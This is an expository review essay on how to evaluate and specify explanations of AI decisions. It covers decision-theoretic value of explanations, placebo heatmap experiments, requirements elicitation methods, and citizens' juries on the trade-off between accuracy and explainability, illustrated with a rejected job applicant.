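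*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that people can also misread AI advice or give it too much or too little weight. Blackwell's theorem cannot predict the effect of these errors, because it assumes Bayesian reasoning. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) proves that when people update their beliefs in some other way, the link between garbling and usefulness generally no longer holds, so a less informative signal may be more useful.

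Nobody can work out from the model or the explanation which lines a manager will skip or how much weight he will give a verdict. To find out, someone has to observe managers making decisions with and without the explanation. This is the strongest formal argument for experiments with people, because it follows from a proof and doesn't depend on how well any particular measure of explanation quality works.

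The argument concerns only whether an explanation is useful for a decision, not whether it is faithful. It also doesn't justify testing explanations on just any group of people. If an explanation helps recruiters by making up for their particular weaknesses, an experiment with students may measure the value of making up for different weaknesses.

### What the argument assumes

The evaluator has to know the utility. The hiring example treats missing a suitable bookkeeper as exactly as bad as wasting an interview, which is why rejecting everybody scores as high as 0.70, but a company might weigh the two errors differently. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest checking many utilities at once. In a choice between two actions, different weights amount to different thresholds, such as interviewing anyone with at least a 20% chance of being suitable. An evaluator can compute the theoretical value for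 each threshold and take the lowest. This probably works only within a plausible range of thresholds, since at 99.9% hardly any CV would change the decision and the value would be close to zero.

Participants also need to know the utility. In *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), Hullman complains that many experiments reveal little because they define the decision too loosely. Her later essay describes researchers who give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then analyse the results with a different one. For example, a manager who interviews every borderline applicant to avoid missing anyone will look careless if the researchers score only accuracy.

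The analysis also requires knowing the true state, at least afterwards. A company rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. The true state can be hard to establish in medicine too. For a demonstration with chest X-rays, Guo, Ustun and Hullman used two blood tests with age-based cut-offs to infer whether patients had heart problems, and labels in the written reports to infer the doctors' decisions.

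The proof also assumes full access to the inputs. If the manager sees only "fail" and an explanation, without the CV, then "eighteen-month employment gap" would be new information even to an ideal reasoner. The ideal reasoner also knows how CVs relate to outcomes across all applicants. The bookkeeper has her own CV, but she has never seen how the model treats anyone else's. She knows much less than the ideal reasoner, so an explanation could help her a great deal. The proof therefore doesn't show that explanations are useless.

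Finally, the evaluator has to estimate the benchmark from data. Every CV is different, so a reasoner fitted to past cases could memorise them and appear perfect. Guo, Ustun and Hullman therefore group similar inputs and accept a grouping only if the score on fresh cases stays close to the score on the original ones. But grouping discards detail, so people who read the full text may know things that the grouped data leave out, and could in principle beat the supposed upper limit.

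### Fake hotel reviews and real beer reviews

Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed two well-known experiments. In the first, from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented, with help from a simple classifier that was right 87% of the time. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews.

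People did no better than chance on their own (51.1%). They reached 61.9% when they saw the classifier's answer. Some participants also saw a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the most weight, and others saw two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake. A further group got a random heatmap, which shaded the same number of words chosen at random. In the reanalysis, the behavioural values were:

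| Explanation shown with the classifier's answer | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.10 |
| Similar examples | 0.08 |
| Random heatmap | 0.07 |

The possible gain was much larger. About half the reviews were fake, so the baseline was about 50%, and an ideal reasoner could have scored at least 87% by copying the classifier. People with heatmaps scored 72.5%. People given one sentence saying that the classifier was about 87% accurate did slightly better, at 74.6%.

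In the second experiment, from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. The reanalysis found gains of about zero. In the original beer results, people's accuracy was 0.82 alone and 0.89 with the model's answer and confidence. Adding highlights for the predicted answer gave 0.88, which was not a significant difference. Highlights chosen by a human expert did not significantly improve accuracy either. However, 70% of participants found the AI's help useful when they saw expert highlights in a version that also marked counter-evidence when the model was unsure, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence.

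The two results are easier to reconcile if explanations mostly make people follow the model more often. Suppose an explanation leads people to replace their own judgement with the model's in a share *d* of cases, chosen without regard to who is right. If the model is right with probability *m* and people with probability *q*, accuracy changes by

*d*(*m* − *q*)

For the hotel reviews, *m* − *q* was 0.87 − 0.51 = 0.36, so switching in a fifth of cases would add about 0.07. For the beer reviews, it was 0.84 − 0.82 = 0.02, so the same switching would add 0.004. The calculation is crude because people don't switch at random, but the original data fit it fairly well. In the beer reviews, highlighting the evidence for the model's answer raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, and the effects roughly cancelled out. In the book reviews, the highlights improved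 accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong, possibly because its mistakes were obvious to most readers.

### What the random heatmaps imply

A random heatmap contains no information about the review or the classifier, yet it produced about two thirds of the real heatmap's gain. Lai and Tan had already found that random heatmaps made people follow the classifier more. Participants accepted 73.4% of the classifier's answers with random heatmaps and significantly more, 78.7%, with real ones, so the real highlights contributed something. But of the two groups, only people with random heatmaps accepted right answers significantly more often than wrong ones.

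A behavioural value of 0.10 can overstate how much people learned from the explanation. About 0.07 could have come from the mere presence of highlighting, which leaves 0.03 for its content. The framework counts both because it measures only improvement in decisions. To separate the two, an experiment needs a placebo explanation as a control.

The distinction matters when the model changes. Jacovi and Goldberg's invented highlights were false, but they indicated when users should trust the output. Lai and Tan's random highlights encouraged people to trust a classifier that happened to be much better than they were. If a screener were worse than the manager at judging bookkeepers, the same encouragement would lower the manager's score. A company that tested the explanation on a good model and kept it for the next version might not notice the drop.

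Placebos don't always improve accuracy. Participants in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) judged how large a model's error was. Every condition included the model's inputs, SHAP scores and performance figures, and some added an explanation written by a language model. Accuracy was 0.450 without a written explanation, 0.479 with a real one and 0.458 with a placebo, which was an explanation written for a different case. None of the differences was significant. Real explanations made people significantly more confident than no written explanation, while the placebos' effect on confidence just missed significance.

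### An audit with a simulated judge

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also apply the framework to auditing. They trained two language models, one on toxic online comments and one on non-toxic comments. The task was to decide whether to flag a model as toxic, given a prompt and the text the model had produced from it. The explanation came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. The explanation listed one to five of the most important features, each with a short description.

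In the demonstration, a language model, Qwen3-14B, took the place of human auditors. It decided whether to flag each case, with and without the list, and it had also written the descriptions. The demonstration therefore shows how to set up an audit as a decision problem, but it cannot measure the behavioural value for people. According to the framework, that value depends on human weaknesses, and Qwen's weaknesses may be different.

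The proof also needs care when applied to audits. In the hiring example, everyone works with the same known model, so the explanation depends only on the input and output. In an audit, the unknown is which model produced the text. Two models might give the same harmless reply to a prompt but have different internal features, in which case a description of those features would give even an ideal reasoner new information. Explanations drawn from inside a model can therefore be useful to auditors who already have the input and output.

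### Requirements that are hard to write as a utility

Information has value in this framework only if it can change what someone does. Suppose the bookkeeper has already accepted another job and will not appeal, whatever she learns. An explanation of her rejection then has a behavioural value of zero, and so does an insulting letter that gives no reasons. Most people would say she is still owed a proper answer, and the European right to an explanation doesn't depend on what she plans to do with it.

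Researchers can partly measure applicants' ability to contest a decision by the share who correctly judge their grounds for an appeal. But an explanation's value depends on whose utility the researchers use. An explanation that persuades wrongly rejected applicants to give up would save the company time and money, so it could have high value for the company and negative value for the applicants.

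A reader of Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* offered a good example. An AI counsellor correctly predicts that a student would regret majoring in physics, and the explanation is that the department mistreats women. Some students might enrol anyway, out of indignation. They would score worse on regret but would be acting on values the score leaves out. The reader thinks they should still get the explanation. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision problem leaves out something that matters.

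It seems better to treat requirements such as dignity as conditions than to add them to the utility, because a term for dignity would require someone to say how many wrongful rejections are worth one applicant who feels respected. The company would first discard explanations that are false, demeaning or useless for an appeal, and then choose the one with the highest behavioural value among the rest. This also excludes random heatmaps, even if their behavioural value is high.

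Even if we set dignity aside, someone has to decide which decision to study and what counts as a good outcome. Hullman accepts that this choice is subjective. An engineer at the company could make it alone, and would probably pick accuracy because it is easy to score. The bookkeeper might care more about whether her parental leave counted against her, and the simplest way to learn what she cares about is to ask her.

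## Interviews, focus groups and design workshops

Software engineers use the word elicitation for finding out what people require of a system. They do this by interviewing people one at a time, leading small group discussions (focus groups), or holding workshops where participants sort, change or sketch designs.

Nguyen and Zhu (2022), in *Towards Better User Requirements*, found that few explainable AI projects ask people what they need before building a system. Many more bring users in at the end, to evaluate a design that already reflects the researchers' intuitions. The requirements then tend to come from researchers' lists of desirable qualities, such as trust or informativeness, which can mean very different things to an expert and a beginner. Many studies also rely on crowdworkers, who don't represent any particular group of users.

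Such lists can miss things that matter at work. *Identifying XAI User Needs*, by Kim, Maathuis and colleagues, reviewed 73 studies in which people evaluated explanations, and interviewed ten people at two financial companies. One company lends to businesses and the other flags possible insurance fraud. Each has an AI system that gives a score and the few factors that contributed most to it. Interviewees at both companies wanted explanations to point to a next step. For example, an engineer described claim investigators who understood why the model had flagged a claim but still asked what they should do about it. Only one of the 73 studies had evaluated whether explanations pointed to a next step. People at the fraud company also wanted a story that connected the separate factors. Nobody at the lender mentioned this, probably because approving a loan is more like checking items one by one.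 However, the interviewees at the fraud company were developers and consultants, so they were passing on what they had heard from claim handlers.

### From an answer to a test

Suppose an interviewer talks to the rejected bookkeeper. It takes several steps to turn her answer into something a developer can build and a tester can check.

| Step | For the bookkeeper |
|---|---|
| Open question | "Think of the last time a company turned you down. What did you want to know?" |
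| Answer | "I was at home with my baby for eighteen months. I couldn't tell if they thought I was just out of work." |
| Coded need | To know how the screener read a break in her employment |
| Requirement | When the screener fails an applicant whose CV shows a break of more than three months, the rejection letter shall state how the screener read the break, so that the applicant can decide whether to ask for a correction. |
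| Acceptance test | Forty people with career breaks each get a letter about their own CV. Half of the letters contain a misreading. Within five minutes, at least 36 people correctly say whether theirs does. |

Coding means giving each passage a label so that researchers can group similar ones. The label is a matter of judgement, and another researcher might have labelled the same answer "wants to know why she failed", which would lead to a different letter. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, collected explanation needs from 66 software users, and two of the researchers sorted them into types. Before they resolved their disagreements, their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

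In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) propose ten properties for the wording of requirements, chosen after a literature review, interviews with three developers and a survey of 20 practitioners. For example, a complete requirement states the actor, the trigger, what the system does and the expected outcome. A verifiable one includes something to measure. A singular one covers only one matter, so if the letter should also tell the bookkeeper whether a different reading would have changed the verdict, that needs its own requirement.

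One of the weakest requirements in one trial was for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand, such as tooltips and clear error messages. A developer couldn't tell from it which parts of the interface confused people, when the explanations should appear or how to check that they worked. The requirement was written with help from a language model, which cut the average time to write a requirement from 111 seconds to 85, but developers saw no significant difference in quality.

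Obaidi and colleagues left correctness out of the ten properties, although practitioners ranked it near the top, because nobody can judge it from the text alone. The bookkeeper's requirement could have all ten and still be wrong if she really wanted to speak to a person, so someone has to check the written version with her. Someone also has to decide on the numbers in the test, because she never mentioned five minutes or 36 people out of 40.

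The company may also find that it should change the system instead of explaining it, an option Obaidi and colleagues include. If the application form had a box for parental leave, fewer applicants would need to know how the screener treated the gap.

The acceptance test in the table checks only whether people understand the letter. A clear letter could still misreport what the model did, so the company needs a separate requirement for faithfulness. For example, if the letter says that the screener treated the break as parental leave, adding "parental leave" to the CV should leave the score unchanged.

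These steps can go wrong from the start. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* ("RE" is requirements engineering), Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) had eight practitioners at Daimler Truck think aloud as they elicited, specified and validated explanation needs for Active Side Guard Assist, a truck safety feature. Three groups collected needs through interviews, brainstorming or an analysis of the driver's tasks. The participants and researchers merged the results into one document, and new groups then wrote specifications and checked them.

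The participants had no shared idea of what an explanation was. Brainstorming drifted towards performance and safety, which are more familiar and easier to measure. The requirements they wrote overlapped with those on fairness and transparency, and they didn't know how to make their requirements testable. By the validation stage, many discussions were about wording rather than whether an explanation would help anyone understand the system or make a decision. The participants who checked compliance struggled with the legal terms and had no lawyer to ask.

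These results are preliminary, and the participants were engineers and researchers, so the study can't show what truck drivers need. But the participants knew the product well, so unfamiliarity with it probably wasn't the main problem. Agreeing at the start on which questions an explanation should answer might have helped.

### Question banks

A question bank is a list of questions that users might ask about an AI system. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, built theirs by working backwards from the technology. They reviewed existing explanation methods, worked out which questions each could answer, and added questions about the system's data, output and performance. This gave nine categories, which in the hiring example might look like this:

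| Category | A question about the screener |
|---|---|
| Input | What data did it learn from? |
| Output | What does "fail" mean, and what can I do with it? |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? |
| How | How does it judge applications in general? |
| Why | Why did it fail this applicant? |
| Why not | Why didn't it pass her? |
| What if | What would it say if her last job had been full-time? |
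| How to be that | What would she have to change to pass? |
| How to still be this | How much could her CV change without changing the verdict? |

They then interviewed 20 people at IBM, mostly designers, who worked on AI products. The interviewees listed questions that their users asked and went through cards showing the categories. The interviews produced 170 user questions. The nine categories, which started from what explanation methods can do, covered 124 of these and missed more than a quarter. Of the other 46, 22 were too specific to one product, such as a request to summarize an article. The remaining 24 led to five new forms of question, for example about what a technical term means.

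The interviews also showed why the same question can need different answers. One interviewee worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. If the weather is the cause, the user can't do anything, but a phone call may fix a smaller problem. Another interviewee, who worked on a clinical tool, said doctors disliked explanations of how the system reached its recommendation, because they already knew how to choose a treatment and wanted help with everything around that decision. Users also tend to ask about the training data when they start using a system, and about particular outputs once they are working with it.

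A follow-up, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), uses the questions to choose explanation techniques and to evaluate the finished design. This is a sensible way to avoid starting with a favourite technique, but it depends on having the right questions, and the original interviewees were speaking for their users.

Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, tested the question bank with users themselves. Twelve art historians used an AI image tool to search museum collections for a task from their own research, and thought aloud for about 25 minutes without being prompted to talk about explanations. Three researchers then matched the transcripts to the bank's 49 questions and had to add 11 more. Many of the new questions were practical, such as what a button does, which museum a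 picture came from, whether the system learns from the user's actions, and who is responsible for it. Some of these are more about usability than about why a model behaves as it does, but a rejected applicant who wants to appeal needs to know who is responsible.

The researchers also had trouble telling some of the original questions apart, and often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" If people who have discussed every question at length can't separate these two, a count of how often users ask each one won't mean much. A question bank seems more useful for reminding researchers what to ask about than for measuring demand.

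### Showing people what they could have

Most applicants have never heard of a counterfactual explanation or a decision tree, so they can't ask for one. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023) therefore showed people examples in *Invisible Users*. They interviewed 32 adults with no technical knowledge of AI about four imagined tasks: estimating the price of their house, checking their risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and learning to recognise birds for an exam.

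The interviewer first asked what information the participant would want for a given goal, such as detecting bias or improving the outcome. The interviewer then showed the participant cards with up to 12 forms of explanation and background information, filled in for that task. Participants ranked the cards that suited the goal, and could change them or sketch new ones. The interviews took 67 minutes on average.

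The comments were specific enough to turn into requirements. People who wanted to improve a prediction about themselves looked for features they could control and ignored the others. People who saw similar cases wanted to compare them side by side, feature by feature. Some participants didn't want an explanation when the AI agreed with them. One said that no information would make a self-driving car acceptable and that they would have to ride in one first.

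Feature attribution was the most widely useful form, chosen more than half of the time for 8 of the 11 goals. But participants tended to assume that the features were independent and caused the outcome, which an attribution does not establish. A bookkeeper who assumed the same might prefer a list of weighted features and wrongly conclude that a shorter gap would have got her the interview. Typical examples also caused confusion. Only seven participants clearly understood that the card showed a representative member of a class, and others may have taken it for a case similar to their own.

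The interviewers had given a short tutorial and confirmed that participants understood the cards before the ranking began, so brief training evidently doesn't prevent every misreading. Jin and colleagues noticed these mistakes only because they asked participants for their reasons.

### Interviews, focus groups and a survey compared

In *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (2025), Obaidi and colleagues compared three ways of asking employees at a large German IT consulting company what they wanted explained in its web-based personnel management software. The researchers held two focus groups of six people, conducted 18 interviews and ran an online survey that received 188 usable answers.

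The researchers also tested when to show people a checklist of types of need. The checklist came from *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024) and covered interaction, system behaviour, privacy and security, domain knowledge and the user interface. One focus group and nine interviewees saw it from the start. The other focus group, the other nine interviewees and everyone in the survey answered without it first, then saw it.

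| | Focus group | Interviews | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw the checklist late | 6 | 9 | 188 |
| Distinct needs per person before the checklist | 3.17 | 10.67 | 1.74 |
| Distinct needs per person after it | 4.50 | 14.78 | 1.94 |
| Distinct needs in total | 27 | 133 | 364 |
| Distinct needs per hour of people's time | 4.5 | 11.5 | 9.3 |

The interviews produced far more distinct needs per person, partly because 188 survey respondents repeat one another more than nine interviewees do. Repetition explains only a little of the difference, though. Even counting repeats, each survey respondent gave about 2.5 needs and each interviewee about 16. The gap almost disappears per hour of work, because an interview takes much longer than a questionnaire and needs an interviewer. A company with 40 hours to spend might do almost as well with a survey if it cares only about the number of needs.

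The methods produced mostly different needs. Of the 133 needs from the late-checklist interviews, 105 appeared in neither the survey nor the focus group, and 336 of the survey's 364 came only from the survey. The interviews and the survey had only 25 in common. The researchers recommend combining the methods. However, the overlap depends on how finely the analyst divides needs, since "how is my leave calculated?" and "why do I have 12 days left?" could count as one need or two. One engineer did most of the coding, and nobody measured whether another would have divided the needs the same way.

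Interviewees who saw the checklist late named more needs on average than those who had it from the start (14.78 against 11.67), although both groups spent about 20 minutes doing so. This suggests that an early checklist narrows people's thinking. But each group had only nine people, and the researchers ran no significance tests. The focus group results are even less certain, because a talkative or quiet group of six could have changed them a lot.

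This study used ordinary personnel software, and Obaidi and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to AI systems. Only 27 of the 133 needs raised in interviews concerned the system's behaviour. Another 54 were about domain knowledge, and 16 were about missing features, which may call for new software more than an explanation. Interviews may not have the same advantage for a hiring model, because its users may find it much harder to say what puzzles them.

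### What people can't easily tell an interviewer

Asked an open question, an applicant who has never dealt with an AI screener has to imagine being rejected by one and guess what she would want to know. The errors people make in such imagined situations are called hypothetical bias. Researchers can offer concrete examples instead, but people then tend to say yes to all of them because an explanation seems to have no downside. Deters and colleagues call this the "why-not mentality", a term from earlier work by Droste and others.

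Explanations can add to people's stress and mental load. Interviewees in *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations* (2024) wanted explanations for searches that needed deep engagement, but thought explanations would only clutter the page in everyday searches. Similarly, a hiring manager might agree to six panels of explanation in a workshop, then ignore them all when reviewing eighty CVs.

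The simplest remedy researchers have tried is to ask about real experiences. *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* surveyed people with open questions about software they had already used. Deters and colleagues had participants name the last three programs they had used and then describe moments when they needed an explanation. This works well enough for existing products if people remember what confused them. It is less useful for a screener that nobody has used yet, where a realistic prototype is probably the best substitute.

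A late checklist helps people identify needs they don't think of on their own. At the consulting company, none of the nine interviewees in the late-checklist group mentioned security or privacy at first, but the group named three such needs after seeing the list. However, the checklist may also bring back the tendency to agree, so some of the 37 distinct needs these interviewees added may be things they would never have missed.

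Another remedy is to let people request explanations while they work. In an earlier study that Deters and colleagues describe, an explainer was available at every point in a program, and the researchers recorded which explanations people opened. Opening an explanation took time, so participants had a reason not to ask for everything. But someone has to write every explanation in advance, including those nobody opens, which is a lot of work for a large system.

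Deters, Droste and Schneider, in *On the Pulse of Requirements Elicitation*, tried to avoid asking altogether. Nine people wore a biometric watch while they worked in Excel on tasks that included three meant to confuse them. The researchers judged from screen recordings when someone needed an explanation, for example because of a long pause or a wrong input. They found 12 such moments in the planned tasks:

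| Signal | Moments it caught | Share of signals that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 5 of 12 | 32% |
| Blood volume pulse | 7 of 12 | 73% |

Four of the nine people had no peaks in skin conductance. The method also doesn't show what a person wants explained, so someone still has to ask. Deters and colleagues later catalogued other signs of a need for explanation, with 17 kinds of user behaviour, such as going back and forth between screens, and 8 kinds of system event. These signs came from people's own reports, so researchers still need to check how well they detect a need in practice. They also wouldn't help with the bookkeeper, who only gets a letter and never uses the screener.

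### When the interviewer steers the answers

The person asking the questions can also influence the result. Rajpura and Meena (2026) studied this in *From Dyad to Triad* with three stroke survivors and three family caregivers at a rehabilitation centre in India. The patients tried a system that reads brain signals while they imagine moving a hand and then helps them move it. Two patients had aphasia, which impairs the use or understanding of language. The facilitators were a neurologist and a rehabilitation physician who already knew the patients from treatment.

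The patients and caregivers watched seven two-minute videos about a woman who has trouble with such a system. In one, her doctor says she is making good progress but the machine gives her 58 out of 100. The videos showed no explanations, and the facilitators asked what information would help her.

The three patients disagreed with one another:

- A woman with a mild attention deficit wanted a short report. She trusted the doctor over the machine's score, but wanted the machine to tell her how to correct her errors.
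- A man who had trouble understanding language wanted a score for every exercise. He trusted the machine's numbers more than the doctor's opinion and also wanted the machine to correct him.
- A man with severe difficulty speaking deferred to the doctor and wanted his family to explain errors to him.

Letting patients choose the level of detail and who explains the errors would make more sense than averaging these answers, which might produce a medium-length report that none of the three patients had asked for. Three people are enough to show that patients differ, but finding out how common each preference is would take a survey in which many more patients rate what matters to them.

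The facilitators helped people answer in several ways. They waited 15 to 30 seconds for a reply and compared a weak brain signal to poor mobile phone reception. The man who wanted detailed scores had not responded to technical questions, but after the phone comparison he asked the system to tell him what mistake he was making. Two of the patients did not answer direct questions about privacy. When a facilitator mentioned that "some sceptical people" might worry about it, two caregivers admitted that they did, and one of those two patients gave an opinion.

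But the facilitators distorted some of the answers. The woman said twice that she wanted a small report, yet one facilitator summed up the discussion by saying that the patients wanted a full one. When the man who trusted the machine said it would be good for it to know his other thoughts, the facilitator didn't ask why and turned to someone else to get the expected worry about privacy. The doctors' presence also mattered. After patients sided with the doctor over the machine, one facilitator remarked that they would have chosen the machine if he or she had not been in the room.

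Rajpura and Meena recommend writing down minority preferences before summarising, following up on surprising answers, and considering anonymous or peer-only sessions when authority is part of the question. The same advice applies to hiring. An applicant who hopes to reapply may tell the company's recruiter that her rejection letter was clear, so someone independent should interview her.

The facilitators often offered two choices, such as a small report or a big one, which made it easier for people with aphasia to answer. But someone who wanted a short report with details on request would have had to pick one of the two. Even careful interviews record only what people say they want, which may not be the explanation that helps them most. Rajpura and Meena leave open whether explanations based on patients' answers would serve patients better than explanations specified by their clinicians.

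## Surveys and citizens' juries

In a survey, many people answer the same questions, so the results can show how common a preference is and whether it changes with the task. A citizens' jury brings a small group of ordinary people together for several days to hear evidence, discuss it and reach conclusions on a policy question. Researchers have used both to find out how much people value explanations of AI systems and what they would give up for them.

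### Rating twelve criteria

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked which properties of an explanation matter most for different purposes. They drew twelve criteria from the literature, partly from Sokol and Flach's checklist, and chose six usage contexts: improving a model, assessing what a system can do, deciding with its help, adjusting how it works with one's own data, learning about a subject from it, and auditing it. In the hiring example, the manager would be deciding with the system's help, and a company trying out the screener before buying it would be assessing what it can do.

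Thirty-five experts on explainable AI, nearly all of them researchers, took the first survey. Each read about one of five applications, chosen at random: investment advice, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk of reoffending. They rated every criterion in each context from 1 ("not important") to 5 ("very important"), except that two experts without experience of developing models skipped the context of improving a model.

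The second survey had 32 crowdworkers who owned financial assets. It covered only investment advice and left out model improvement. Most knew little about explainable AI, so the workers first did a short exercise for each criterion. They read its definition and picked which of two explanations of a film recommendation met the criterion better. Anyone who got fewer than half of the exercises right could not continue.

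The combined average ratings for three of the contexts were:

| Criterion | What the explanation should do | Assessing a system | Deciding with its help | Auditing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Be true to how the AI reaches its recommendations | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Translucence | Be open about its own limitations | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Uncertainty communication | Reflect how sure the AI is | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
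| Stability | Stay consistent for similar cases | 4.06 | 3.88 | 3.97 |
| Comprehensibility | Be easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Interactivity | Answer follow-up questions | 3.78 | 4.06 | 3.93 |
| Completeness | Cover everything the AI uses, or apply to many of its recommendations | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Actionability | Help people decide what to do next | 3.78 | 3.97 | 3.34 |
| Personalization | Suit the person's needs and preferences | 3.94 | 3.58 | 2.87 |
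| Coherence | Fit what the person already knows about the subject | 3.69 | 3.43 | 3.27 |
| Compactness | Give only what is necessary | 3.58 | 3.09 | 2.84 |
| Novelty | Tell the person something new or surprising | 2.75 | 3.18 | 2.73 |

Faithfulness had the highest average across all contexts in both groups. Completeness changed rank the most, from eleventh for assessing a system to third for auditing it, while comprehensibility fell from joint first to seventh. One participant explained that newcomers may benefit when an explanation leaves out some details, and may only want to assess the model for their own use. An auditor who misses a component might miss the fault. Compactness scored 0.74 points lower for auditing than for assessing, but fell only from tenth to eleventh because its score was already low.

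The experts rated faithfulness (4.61) and stability (4.27) highest for improving a model, and personalization (2.67) lowest. Both groups also rated translucence and uncertainty communication highly in every context, two criteria that few explanation methods support.

### How far the ratings can be trusted

Among the experts, the importance of the criteria differed significantly between contexts (p = 0.038) but not between applications (p = 0.371). Only about seven experts saw each application, however, so this result doesn't establish that a list of priorities for auditing a loan model also works for auditing a hiring model. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, an average of seven ratings has a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way, which is more than the whole rise in the rating for completeness between assessing and auditing. The experts on hiring and the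 experts on medicine could have disagreed a good deal without the survey detecting it.

Liao and colleagues had also picked only high-stakes applications, which excluded differences in stakes, one of the main ways applications differ. They gave the lack of a significant difference as one reason for asking the crowdworkers only about investment.

The comparison between experts and workers has a similar problem. The researchers found no significant difference in how context shifted the two groups' ratings (p = 0.529), so they discuss the combined results first. But failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the groups agree. To show that, the researchers would have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter and collect enough ratings to rule out anything larger.

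Some of the gaps between experts and workers look large. For assessing a system, experts rated compactness 4.00 and workers rated it 3.12, so the combined score of 3.58 is not close to either group's rating. For adjusting a system, experts rated personalization 2.94 and workers rated it 4.09. For decision support, interactivity ranked first among experts and seventh among workers. Across all contexts, the two groups differed significantly in which criteria they favoured (p = 0.002). Liao and colleagues suggest that experts may favour interactivity because their field has been discussing it. The workers also saw only the investment example, so some of the gap could come from the application.

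Neither survey covers the rejected bookkeeper's situation, because Liao and colleagues did not include contesting a decision as a usage context. The results for auditing are also weak, because nobody checked whether the people who provided them had any auditing experience.

Participants can also rate every criterion highly without giving anything up, and 32 of the 36 averages in the table are above the middle of the scale. A participant can call both completeness and compactness very important, but a company usually has to give up some of one to get more of the other. Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights when comparing explanation methods, but the ratings don't measure how much of one criterion people would exchange for another. To measure that, researchers have to make people choose between more of one criterion and more of another.

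### Two juries and three systems

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in England, in Coventry and Manchester, considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, and a patient safety research centre in Manchester commissioned the juries. The two main accounts are *Project explAIn* (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, 2019) and *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021). Both accounts describe the same 36 people, so they are not independent evidence.

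The organisers advertised for jurors, mostly on a job website, and 451 people applied. They chose 18 for each jury to match the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match the range of views in a national survey on automated decisions. Each juror received £500 for five days. The Jefferson Center, an American organisation whose staff led the discussions, lists the recruitment as random selection, but the organisers could choose only from people who had answered an advert.

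The jurors spent the first two days hearing from four expert witnesses. One explained the trade-off, one explained the law, one argued for accuracy and one argued for explanations. Three independent people checked all the materials for bias. Over the next two days the jurors discussed four cases: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. After each discussion they voted anonymously for one of three systems and could give up to three reasons.

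| System | Accuracy | Explanation | Strokes | Kidneys | Job applicants | Offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system | 75% | Full: people can trace the reasoning from start to end | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Random forest | 85% | Partial: people know which factors matter, but not how | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Deep learning | 95% | None | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the medical cases, nearly everyone chose the most accurate system. The jurors wanted a fast, correct decision and thought an explanation could come later. They also doubted that an explanation would be much use to a patient who couldn't change the factors behind the decision. One juror compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner doesn't need to know the order the balls came out.

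In the case about job applicants, 27 of the 36 jurors gave up some accuracy to get at least a partial explanation. They wanted applicants to be able to challenge a rejection or improve their next application, and evidence that the system wasn't biased. Accuracy mattered less because they didn't think a vacancy necessarily has one best candidate.

Jurors' reasons are more useful than their votes for writing requirements. For example, jurors in Coventry pointed out that applicants might learn from the random forest that they had missed an essential criterion, but not which one. That explanation would be little help to the bookkeeper with their next application. Even so, 14 of the 18 jurors voted for the random forest.

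### Does medicine need fewer explanations?

van der Veer and colleagues conclude that policymakers should consider separate rules for different domains instead of a general right to an explanation. The ICO's guidance for organisations, which drew on the juries, takes a similar line. ICO's *Explaining AI in practice* helps organisations choose a type of explanation to suit their sector and the use they make of AI.

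But the jurors considered only two medical cases and two others, and the two pairs differed in their witnesses as well as their domain. The witnesses for the medical cases included a support worker from a stroke charity and a patient waiting for a kidney, who needed an accurate match. The witnesses for the other cases were recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, so the jurors did not hear from anyone whose job application a machine had rejected.

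The kidney case was also mostly about people who get a kidney. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute acknowledge that the wording may have led jurors to think about the majority who receive a correct decision. When they showed the results to people from industry, some asked whether the jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis. A patient whom a system has wrongly passed over for a transplant may, like the bookkeeper, want to know whether they have grounds to object. The jurors' reasons seem to depend more on what the person can do with the explanation than on whether the case is medical.

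Most jurors also cared less about explaining an AI decision where a human wouldn't normally explain one, a standard that could work against the bookkeeper. If a company has always sent rejections without reasons, this standard would let the company keep doing so with an AI screener.

### What five days of discussion add

A juror hears arguments from both sides and has to give reasons to other people, which should produce a better-informed answer than a few minutes with a questionnaire. But it is hard to tell how much the discussion changed anyone's mind. Before the juries, the organisers asked only how comfortable people were with automating more decisions, so there is no earlier vote on the trade-off to compare with the final one.

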